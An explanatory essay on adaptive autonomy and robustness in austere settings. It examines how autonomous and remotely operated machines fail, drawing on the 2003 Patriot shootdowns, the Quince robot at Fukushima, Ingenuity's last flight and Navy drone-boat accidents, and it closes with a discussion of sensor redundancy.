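# Adaptive autonomy in high-risk, austere settings: why robustness matters when failure can kill

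## What is adaptive autonomy, and what makes a setting austere?

Adaptive autonomy is the ability of a machine, or of a machine and its operator together, to change how they work as conditions change. It matters most in austere settings, which are places with little infrastructure, poor communications, few spare parts and no quick help, such as battlefields and towns hit by an earthquake. Armies and rescue services send robots and drones there because people sent there can be killed. An autonomous teammate is a machine that makes its own decisions in carrying out part of a shared task, while people depend on the result.

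Imagine a tracked robot carrying a soldier with a shattered leg along a farm track towards an armoured ambulance. An operator several kilometres away drives it through a camera. Smoke from a burning field turns the picture grey. A minute later the robot passes behind a low ridge and its radio connection drops. This is a lost link, the loss of the radio or data connection between a machine and its operator. The robot now needs a fallback, the action a machine takes when it can no longer pursue its task safely. It can stop, turn back or try to go on, and the soldier cannot control which it does.

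Ukrainian soldiers have faced something close to this invented scene. *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, from UA.News, describes a robot named Gimli that got stuck in mud in an open field while carrying a wounded soldier. The brigade sent a smaller robot, Ardal, which pulled it free. The whole operation took more than six hours.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

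A person steered the robot in the smoke by remote control until the link dropped. It still counted as a robot under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the people who test American military machines. The guidebook uses "robot" for any powered machine that executes actions under human control, computer control or a mixture of the two. Autonomy is a separate property, the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control.

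The guidebook also classifies systems by the human's role. The operator of a remotely piloted vehicle is "in the loop" because the vehicle needs that person's judgement to function. A supervisor who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down is "on the loop". When the human is "out of the loop", the machine runs without human input or oversight. Losing the communications link has this effect even when nobody intended it.

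*Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques*, a review by Chen, Abbod and Shieh (2019), defines a system as autonomous relative to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties. The system must reach those goals under those uncertainties without outside intervention. A traditional robot arm on a production line is automatic because it repeats its programmed movement whatever the state of its surroundings, so it copes with almost no uncertainty. A robot that finds its own way round a fallen tree is autonomous with respect to fallen trees, but may be unable to navigate in smoke. This definition is more useful than the one in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which says that an autonomous system governs itself and adapts to unforeseen events, while automation depends on external control. Read literally, that groups machines that run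 a fixed program, such as washing machines, with machines that a person steers, such as radio-controlled cars.

One vehicle can belong to several of these classes. *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR* (2025), a paper on search and rescue, describes exercises in casualty evacuation. In the first experiment, people drove the ground vehicle by remote control because it could not navigate fast enough alone. In a later one, it drove itself safely at high speed, but a separate control station still planned the route and sent it to the vehicle, so only the driving was autonomous. Published scales grade such mixtures in levels, but a single number doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over.

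### Two meanings of adaptive autonomy

Adaptive autonomy can mean that a machine changes its own behaviour. For example, a robot whose tracks slip in mud might slow down and recalculate the power for each track. Control engineers call this adaptive control. The term can also mean that control shifts between the machine and a human. An operator might steer by hand through a village, let the robot drive on an open track, and take over again at a junction. Each transfer of control during a task is a handover, and the research literature calls the arrangement adaptive automation.

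The two are so easily confused that Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed concepts up to fifty years old to distinguish them more clearly. Bertheussen, Vatn and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems, think adaptive automation could improve performance by balancing work between people and machines, but they look to evidence to determine whether it does.

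The distinction matters in the smoke because self-adjustment needs only the sensors and computer on board, while a handover to the operator needs a working link and a person who knows what is going on. Once the link is lost, control can shift only towards the machine. The two kinds of adaptation can also interfere with each other. If a robot compensates for a failing track without alerting its operator, the operator sees no sign of trouble until the robot can no longer compensate, and then has to take over at the worst moment of the drive with little warning.

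### The operating envelope and what happens at its edge

Every machine has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers designed it to work and have shown that it does. Chen, Abbod and Shieh give the example of a car that has to hold a steady speed. A system that controls only the accelerator is enough on a road without obstacles. Adding computer vision and steering widens the envelope, because the car can then avoid obstacles at the same speed.

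Learned components make the edge of the envelope hard to find because they come with no list of the conditions they can handle. For a vision system trained on clear daylight pictures, smoke is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that a system could notify its user when it reaches the edge, or that designers could add a safety margin around the conditions they expect. They concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and that how to validate an envelope remains an open research question.

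Machines differ greatly in how they behave once they get there. Under graceful degradation, performance falls gradually and visibly as conditions worsen. For example, a robot slows down little by little and reports that it is doing so. Brittleness is a sudden, large loss of performance when conditions move slightly beyond those expected. Larwood and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, in which a machine learns from trial and reward and stores what it learns in something like a lookup table. If a situation never came up in training, the machine finds no entry for it and has no response.

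### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when conditions differ from those engineers designed or trained the system for. Published definitions differ on what counts as acceptable. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), a review of robots that perform parts of an operation by themselves, lists three of these definitions.

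One definition of robustness is the ability to react appropriately to abnormal circumstances, so a system "may be correct without being robust". By this definition, a robot that recognises it cannot see through smoke and pulls into a ditch is robust, even though it has not delivered its passengers. Another definition is insensitivity to small deviations in the assumptions, which covers a thin haze but not a wall of smoke. A third is how insensitive a system is to effects that its design did not consider. The robot in the ditch does badly by this definition, since the smoke changed what it did. This definition is also hard to test against, because anyone who writes an effect into a test plan has already considered it.

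For a machine with a passenger, appropriate reaction seems the most useful standard, provided that someone defines "appropriate". Other sources use similar standards. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide to military ethics, says a system should handle situations outside its intended design without failing catastrophically. Larwood and colleagues ask whether performance degrades gracefully near the edge of the design domain or slightly outside it.

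Reliability is a narrower property. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A robot that has covered a thousand kilometres of dry track without a fault is reliable, but it may sink in a wet field. Another robot that crosses mud, snow and rubble equally well is robust to terrain, but it is unreliable if its battery connector shakes loose on every tenth trip, whatever the ground. Usage varies, though. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020), which grew out of work with robots underground and in nuclear facilities, counts reliability as part of robustness.

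Adaptivity is the ability to change behaviour in response to conditions, but it does not guarantee good performance. A robot that adjusts its steering using camera images may respond to smoke in those images and then drive worse than a robot with fixed settings. A vehicle with very wide tracks can cross soft ground without adapting at all.

NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) contrasts resilience more sharply with robustness in teams of robots, where robustness often relies on costly spare capacity and on uncertainties and adversaries that the designers already know. Resilient teams overcome adversity by using their diversity and redundancy, and often by rearranging themselves to gain an ability they lacked at the start. Gimli was not robust to that field, but the team of Gimli, Ardal and the people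 directing them was resilient.

These properties limit how much a machine can safely do alone. Nagy and Haidegger argue that surgical autonomy cannot increase without more robustness, because each unexpected event may force an unwanted handover to a surgeon who has become less aware of the situation while the machine worked. In an austere setting, there may be no surgeon nearby to take over.

### What austerity removes

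Engineers develop most autonomous systems for places nearly as well supplied as an operating theatre, which has light, mains power and trained staff. Their designs rely on assumptions that nobody notices until they prove false.

The most obvious assumption is that a robot can always contact a person or a larger computer. In *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR*, a responder requests a vehicle by smartphone, a control station computes the route, and the vehicle receives it and sets off. Hills, jamming or damaged masts can block any of the messages this process depends on, and a robot that waits for its next instruction may wait forever.

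Satellite positioning supports a second assumption, that the machine can determine its location. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so jammers can overpower them, and rock and concrete can block them. A robot can still estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip, and the error grows with distance. Without an accurate position, a robot may fail its mission and cannot reliably use the popular fallback of returning to where it started.

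A map shows an area as it was when it was surveyed. Shelling, floods and collapsed buildings can make it inaccurate within hours, and a route planner that relies on it can then send a robot to a bridge that no longer exists.

Designers of ordinary robots can also ignore the energy used while waiting, because a charger is close. In the field, a motionless robot still drains its battery by running its radio and computer. Dagens, in *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots*, mentions an evacuation near Pokrovsk that took around seven hours, through mud and possible minefields. On a mission that long, every pause to look more carefully leaves less energy for the drive home.

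Austere settings also make repair difficult. A warehouse operator can accept a breakdown a week because a technician can walk over and fix the machine. Near the front, Dagens reports, soldiers enter dangerous ground to recover disabled robots, so a breakdown can endanger the people the machine was meant to protect. The danger also makes spare parts scarce. Evacuating a single casualty can require several machines, as the title of Murdoch (2026), *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, suggests.

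Autonomous systems commonly hand hard cases to an expert, but in austere settings they cannot rely on that either, because the only person beside the robot may be the patient. *ATRACT* (2026), a paper on assessing the wounded by drone, describes triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, when medics cannot reach the injured and have to decide promptly with little medical information.

Time is the last and perhaps the most important loss. Most designers assume that a delay will waste money or try people's patience. Military medicine has long followed the "Golden Hour", the principle that rapid evacuation and early treatment greatly improve survival, which *ATRACT* traces to the Vietnam War. Cheap air-defence weapons have since made helicopter evacuation much more dangerous. According to *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, a Censor.NET summary of reporting by The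 New York Times, wounded Ukrainians wait several days because drones attack them and the medics. Some die in the trenches, and others lose limbs that faster care could have saved. Distance adds to the problem. Vivdych (2026), in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*, reports on a soldier who needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a ground robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground.

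These losses compound one another. A robot without satellite positioning relies more on its operator to see where it is, but the jamming that blocked the positioning signal may also have blocked the operator's video feed.

### Why the worst plausible case sets the target

Larwood and colleagues call a system high-stakes when its errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and oversight is unlikely to reverse a mistake. Average performance is a poor guide for designing such systems.

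Suppose that developers run two evacuation robots on a hundred test trips each, ten of them through smoke. The fast robot takes 40 minutes per trip, but on two of the smoky trips it loses its way with the casualty aboard. The slow robot takes 60 minutes and always arrives. The fast robot succeeds on 98% of its trips overall, but on only 80% of those through smoke. On a front where the enemy lays smoke across every route, it would strand about twenty casualties in a hundred.

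An average therefore depends as much on the mix of test conditions as on the machine. Nagy and Haidegger note the same problem in surgery, where an expert who takes on high-risk patients may have a higher patient mortality rate than a beginner who avoids them.

The slow robot may be the worse choice for a man who is bleeding heavily, because twenty more minutes may be the greater danger. Designers have to compare the robots by lives and limbs lost, which requires an estimate of how often each kind of trip will occur. Often nobody knows those frequencies, or an enemy controls them. Designers then do better to ask how the machine behaves in the worst conditions that could plausibly arise. They have to limit the question to plausible conditions because no small robot survives a direct artillery hit, and a design that had to survive one could never be fielded. The Department of Defense guidebook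 applies similar reasoning to testing when it calls for robust tests of the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones.

In ordinary safety engineering, the standard response to the worst case is to stop. Run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit, often relies on this response. The monitor needs something safe to switch to, and stopping works in a warehouse because a motionless robot there endangers almost nobody. Murdoch reports that evacuation robots in Ukraine come under artillery fire and attack by FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Stopping in an open field there would make the robot and its patient a stationary target.

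The right fallback therefore depends on the place and the patient. Stopping may be correct under trees two hundred metres from the ambulance, but in the open, with a man who is losing blood, it may be fatal. Engineers justify trusting a machine in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot in the smoke, they would have to name a fallback for each stretch of the route and justify it over the alternatives, including leaving the soldier where he was.

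## How do autonomous systems fail when conditions change, and what has that cost?

The robot in the smoke was a made-up example, but real machines have failed in similar ways. Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2025 a US Navy drone boat capsized the boat that was towing it and threw the captain into the water. In three other failures, the only reported damage was to equipment. Engineers lost a robot inside a wrecked Japanese reactor building and a helicopter on Mars, and two more drone boats collided off California.

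These machines differed widely in autonomy. People steered the robot in Japan by remote control, Patriot crews supervised a computer, and nobody could intervene while the helicopter was flying.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system made up of a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its computer turns radar echoes into tracks, which are running records of each object's position and apparent type. The system fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

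John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so a wrong classification is both more likely and more dangerous.

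The Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, and Hawley's studies had found that the engagement logic could not handle ambiguous situations reliably enough for ordinary air defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and kept using it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but says it had no effect.

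Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot air defence system misidentified a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their display, heading straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

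A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the mistake. In IFF, a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might give no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not use it without knowing about the failure.

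All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted identification signal, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry held that the missing codes made the accident more likely. They may not have been decisive, since a power failure on the aircraft could have disabled both signals.

The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the computer worked apart from the crew.

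The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different parts of the encounter. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

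On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published accounts conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and decided that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command centre ordered two launches. The official summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

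According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired after the loss of the Tornado, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Electromagnetic interference in the radar then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

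Hawley's team read documents from the inquiry boards, which gives his version some weight, but Central Command's summary is the official finding. Other evidence suggests that Patriot could make both kinds of error. In a 2004 news story preserved in the AI Incident Database, a reporter who had been inside a Patriot command post described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. A technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting at them not to shoot.

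Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, shot down friendly aircraft. The error rate looks much lower, at about one in 20,000, when those two aircraft are compared with the roughly 41,000 flights that the coalition made over the same thirty days.

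Both figures describe the same performance. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft means that a large share of the shots are fired at friends. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. The change in the mix of objects in the air was enough to defeat the design, without any clever tactics by Iraq.

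The shootdowns also left the coalition less protected. After the second one, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order made Patriot unusable, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. Other crews still find it hard to tell returning aircraft from incoming weapons. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, as aircraft were returning to a carrier whose strike group was under Houthi attack.

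### Quince and its cable

The battery that fired at the Tornado had only a weak link to its headquarters, and Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, depended on a single cable. Engineers adapted Quince for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the tsunami of March 2011, when radiation made the reactor buildings too dangerous for people to explore. Trials at a similar plant had indicated that radio would be unreliable inside such buildings (Nagatani and colleagues, 2013, *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using Mobile Rescue Robots*). The engineers therefore gave Quince a communication cable, through which operators drove it and received its camera pictures.

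On 20 October 2011, the robot Quince went up through the Unit 2 reactor building to survey it. The plan assumed that its cable would survive the journey in both directions, but the cable failed on the third floor on the way back, and the operators lost video and control at the same time. Quince could not find its own way out, and radiation made it too dangerous to retrieve. The cable failure injured nobody, but the plant's owner lost a robot that it needed.

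The engineers had tested for the communications problem and chosen a sensible remedy, a cable. Unlike a radio link, a cable can catch or break, and each corner and staircase on the route makes that more likely.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity relied on visible ground features, such as pebbles, to work out how fast it was moving. Its software tracked them from one picture to the next using a downward-facing camera. This works over textured, fairly flat terrain, but smooth sand has few features to track.

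NASA planned up to five flights for its Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, in 2021, and it had made 71 by January 2024. By then its route had reached steep sand ripples with few features. The 71st flight ended in an emergency landing, so on 18 January the team ordered a short vertical flight to determine the helicopter's location. It rose to about 12 metres, hovered and began to descend. The team lost contact with it around the time it reached the ground.

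Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on Earth could have taken control of the helicopter. Engineers learned what had happened from data and photographs that arrived afterwards. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely sequence: the navigation software had too few surface features to track, so it produced poor velocity estimates, and the helicopter touched down while moving sideways too fast. It then struck the slope of a ripple and pitched and rolled so sharply that the blades broke. The investigators could not inspect the wreck, and they acknowledge that other sequences would also fit the data.

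The camera was photographing what was there, so an ordinary sensor failure does not explain the helicopter's crash on its 72nd flight. The previous 71 flights offered little assurance about that one because most of them had tested the helicopter over ground that suited its software.

### The drone-boat trials of 2025

The evidence on the Navy's drone boats is much thinner and comes from journalists. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel at Channel Islands Harbor in California on 23 June 2025 when the vessel reportedly received an inadvertent command. It accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. People towing a boat assume it will not start moving under its own power. Published reports do not establish who or what issued the command, or whether the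 captain had any way to cut the engine.

The second accident happened the following month, in a test off the California coast. Reuters, which obtained videos, reports that one drone boat stalled and that, while officials worked on the software fault, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before it rode up onto the other. Stopping left the stalled boat exposed, as it would an evacuation robot in an open field.

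One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from another supplier. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said that it stood behind its product, and the pause alone does not establish that its software was at fault. If the anonymous account is right, the weak point was the communication between different companies' systems, and each supplier could have tested its own part without finding a problem.

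### How the failures worked

Ingenuity is the clearest case of shifted inputs, because images of bare sand were unlike those its software could use. Patriot's inputs shifted less obviously. The Tornado's descent was normal for an aircraft returning to land and well within the criteria the computer used. The change was in how often aircraft with that profile were friendly. An alarm for unusual inputs might have caught the sand but would probably have missed the Tornado.

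Quince's reliance on its cable was obvious to everyone who worked with it. The Tornado's reliance on a power supply was hidden. Its crew believed that they were announcing themselves as friendly, the Patriot crew believed that a friendly aircraft would answer, and neither could see the fault that made both beliefs false. (Later sections come to ways of surviving the loss of a sensor or a link.)

The Patriot mistakes were hard to catch because they looked certain. The display showed a missile symbol, and the inquiry's account mentions no sign of how loosely the object fitted that description. In Central Command's version of the F/A-18 case, agreement between batteries made matters worse. The operators treated the reports as independent, although the batteries were the same kind of machine observing the same sky. If each of two batteries mistakes a jet for a missile once in a hundred encounters,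 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same jet once in ten thousand. If whatever causes one error also causes the other, both will be wrong once in a hundred, and the second report adds almost nothing.

A machine can also read its input correctly and respond wrongly. Patriot correctly detected no reply from the Tornado, but its rules treated silence as a sign of an enemy missile, even though an aircraft with a broken transmitter is also silent. The towed drone boat may be a similar case. If the reports are right, it received a command and carried it out when any movement was dangerous.

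In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 shootdown resulted from a failure in the interaction between people and machine. The tactical director understood "ready" as a state of preparation, but in automatic mode, going to "ready" removed the last obstacle to firing. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement to give people more control, but it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

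Larwood and colleagues offer a way to look for such faults before a system exists. Analysts draw the activities of the human and the machine side by side, each as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Arrows between the loops mark exchanges that can fail. For each arrow, the analysts ask whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it, and then ask six questions about the machine itself. The table applies these six questions to the cases above.

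| Failure mode | Question about the machine | Where it appears in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to inputs of a given kind? | Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave no measure of its accuracy on friendly aircraft |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern? | Broad criteria put aircraft descending towards a battery at particular risk |
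| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same response? | No published account of the four cases describes this |
| Stability | How much does a small change of input alter the output? | A change in the Tornado's flight path would probably have removed its missile label |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine handle and report confidence? | The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol and had little else to go on |
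| Robustness | Does performance fall gracefully near the edge of the design domain? | Ingenuity's velocity estimates became too poor for a safe landing over bare sand |

The last step is to trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, because some designs damp an error and others amplify it. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a warning light that turns green above 50% and red below it. A reading that hovers around 50% makes the light flicker. The flicker does no harm if the next component doesn't respond to small changes, but another unstable component could magnify it. Patriot's automatic mode had little to damp an error, since a wrong label led directly to a launch unless someone stepped in.

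The evidence for the method is weak. Its worked example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences faster than a controller can understand them, so the controller either ignores the advice or follows it blindly. Nobody has yet tested whether teams of analysts find more real faults with the method than without it. Filling in a table is also easier after an accident than before one, since an analyst in 2002 would have had to think of asking what "ready" means in automatic mode.

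### Woods's theory of brittleness

David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people and machines cope with surprise, has proposed an explanation for why autonomous systems so often fail suddenly. Hawley cites his early work on the "brittleness problem" in automated systems. Woods developed the idea in *Four Concepts for Resilience and the Implications for the Future of Resilience Engineering* (2015) and *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018).

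Woods argues that every system has a limit to what it can handle because its resources are limited. The world keeps changing, so events will sooner or later reach that limit, however well the designers chose it. A brittle system then collapses suddenly. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to extend what it can handle when something unexpected happens, usually by bringing in extra capacity that normal operation does not need.

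An autonomous system can fail suddenly because its good performance hides how much it is compensating for a problem. For example, a robot may compensate for a failing track until it runs out of capacity to do so, which Woods calls "saturation."

A brittle system can therefore do well in tests, because its performance in the tested conditions does not show how far it will drop outside them. Suppose two robots drive through smoke. One completes 95% of its trips in clear air, 85% in haze, 70% in moderate smoke and 50% in dense smoke. The other completes 99%, 99%, 98% and 5%. If testing stops at moderate smoke, the second robot will score higher in every condition, and the most important difference, in dense smoke, will appear only in the field.

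The theory fits Ingenuity well, since the helicopter went from a hover to destruction within seconds after nearly three years of success. It also fits Quince, because a cable either carries a signal or does not. Patriot fits less neatly. When friendly aircraft filled the sky, it kept intercepting ballistic missiles and left tens of thousands of friendly flights unharmed, so its average performance would show no sudden drop. The sudden change happened within single encounters, when one missing reply led the system to treat a friendly aircraft as a target. Hawley's narrower use of "brittle", for logic that cannot handle ambiguity, describes Patriot better than a general drop at a boundary does.

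The theory also becomes circular if every failure counts as proof that a system had reached its boundary, because no failure could then contradict it. Engineers can avoid this by worsening one condition step by step and measuring performance at each step, which would show whether performance drops suddenly and at what point. None of the published accounts of these accidents includes such measurements.

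### Were these simply human errors?

Many people would reject the word "brittleness" for these cases and blame the people and organisations involved. There is good evidence for this view in the British inquiry, which lists eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Only one, the missile classification criteria, concerns what engineers had programmed into Patriot. Another is the fault in the aircraft's IFF. The other six include rules of engagement, training, missing codes, a battery without its communications equipment, and air routes planned without accounting for the batteries' positions.

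American evidence supports the same conclusion. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". The only source on what went wrong in the drone-boat trials mentions human error as well as software. Ingenuity also depended on people, who chose where it flew.

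Hawley accepts most of these facts but draws a different conclusion. Tests before the war had indicated that Patriot misclassified tracks. The people responsible for the system assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out what the rest was. On this view, the crew's judgement was an untested component of the system, so its failure is evidence about the design as well as the crew.

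The details of the shootdowns support him. Crews with the same training and the same trust in the computer made nine sound engagements against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an order to make launchers ready would not by itself have fired anything. "Human error" is an incomplete description when the same order is harmless in one configuration and lethal in another that looks much the same to the person giving it. The inquiry also found that a working Mode 4 reply would have kept the Tornado from being classified as a missile and so prevented the engagement. Nobody would then have died, even with the crew just as hurried and as trusting of the computer.

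The objection still applies to anyone who attributes the brittleness to the software alone. A wider picture of the airspace, or a crew with more practice at recognising false alarms, might have saved the Tornado without any change to the software. Hawley himself says that crews who learn by rote become brittle in the same sense as the algorithms. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. His statement is consistent with calling the whole arrangement of computer, crew, codes and radio links brittle, but not with blaming the operators alone.

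The Army later revised Patriot's software to correct faults that had surfaced in Iraq, then tested it with a unit of soldiers. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. That counts against the idea that the crews of 2003 were unusually careless, and against the idea that better software would be enough. But the unit had not been trained to the required standard, so the test could not show how the new software would have performed with expert crews. Hawley is also not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode eleven years before the shootdowns. His position would be stronger if someone had run the same scenarios with well-trained and poorly trained crews, in both modes, and counted the friendly aircraft they shot down.

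## How can a machine keep working when its sensors, links or footing fail?

Quince depended on a single cable, and Ingenuity on a single camera. The obvious remedy is to add a second device that can do the same job, but this redundancy helps much less when both devices can fail from the same cause, as with the two Patriot batteries. Machines in austere settings therefore also need ways to carry on with whatever still works.

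### Why a second sensor may not help

Suppose a robot can steer by either a camera or a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Each sensor fails to give usable data 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), or one minute in 400.

Now suppose that thick dust fills the air 3% of the time and blinds both sensors. Each sensor still fails 5% of the time, 3% because of dust and 2% from causes of its own. The two now fail together about 3% of the time, nearly always because of dust, with coincidental failures in clear air adding 0.04%. This joint failure rate is about twelve times what it would be if the failures were independent, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Engineers call the loss of both sensors to a single cause a common-cause failure.

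Adding a third sensor that dust also blinds leaves the chance of all the sensors failing together at 3%. If the robot can instead feel its way with its legs, and this fails 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to dust, all three methods fail together only about 0.6% of the time. A poor sensor can therefore be more useful than a good one if it fails for different reasons than the existing sensors.

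Designers look for sensors that depend on different physics. Cameras need light and visible texture. Lidar supplies its own light but needs distinctive shapes, while thermal cameras need differences in temperature, which caves often lack. Radar can work through smoke. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that one university team drove ground robots through smoke-filled passages using only radar to navigate.

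Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together. Team CERBERUS, which won the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots that search underground, used robots with both cameras and lidar. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, report that artificial smoke on the course gave the cameras false features to track and could also produce false lidar distances. Keeping only the strongest reflection from each laser beam is a possible remedy for the lidar errors. A long white corridor caused trouble for both sensors even without smoke, because its walls had no texture for the cameras to track and their smooth, parallel surfaces gave the lidar the same shape all the way along.

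Extra equipment can also introduce a new shared cause of failure. The Australian team CSIRO Data61 had its robots scan for Bluetooth signals because mobile phones were among the objects they had to find. According to Kottege and colleagues, the scans significantly degraded the network that connected the robots, which used the same radio band. The team discovered this only in tests after a competition round in 2020, and removed the scanner from its ground robots.

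*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes two mishaps that a Czech and Canadian team had at that round. One robot snapped off all its radio relays in a tight turn because engineers had left the relays out of the software's model of the robot's shape. Later, a power cut disconnected the operator from most of the robots, but the radio network kept working because it ran on batteries instead of the building's power supply.

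### Finding the way without satellites or a map

Without satellite positioning or a reliable map, a robot has to work out where it is from its own measurements.

The robot first estimates its motion. Software compares each lidar scan with the previous one and finds the shift and rotation that best align them. It usually combines this with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and sometimes with counts of wheel turns or leg movements. Adding up these small movements gives a position, but if the estimates run 1% too long, the calculated position will be off by seven metres after the robot has travelled 700 metres.

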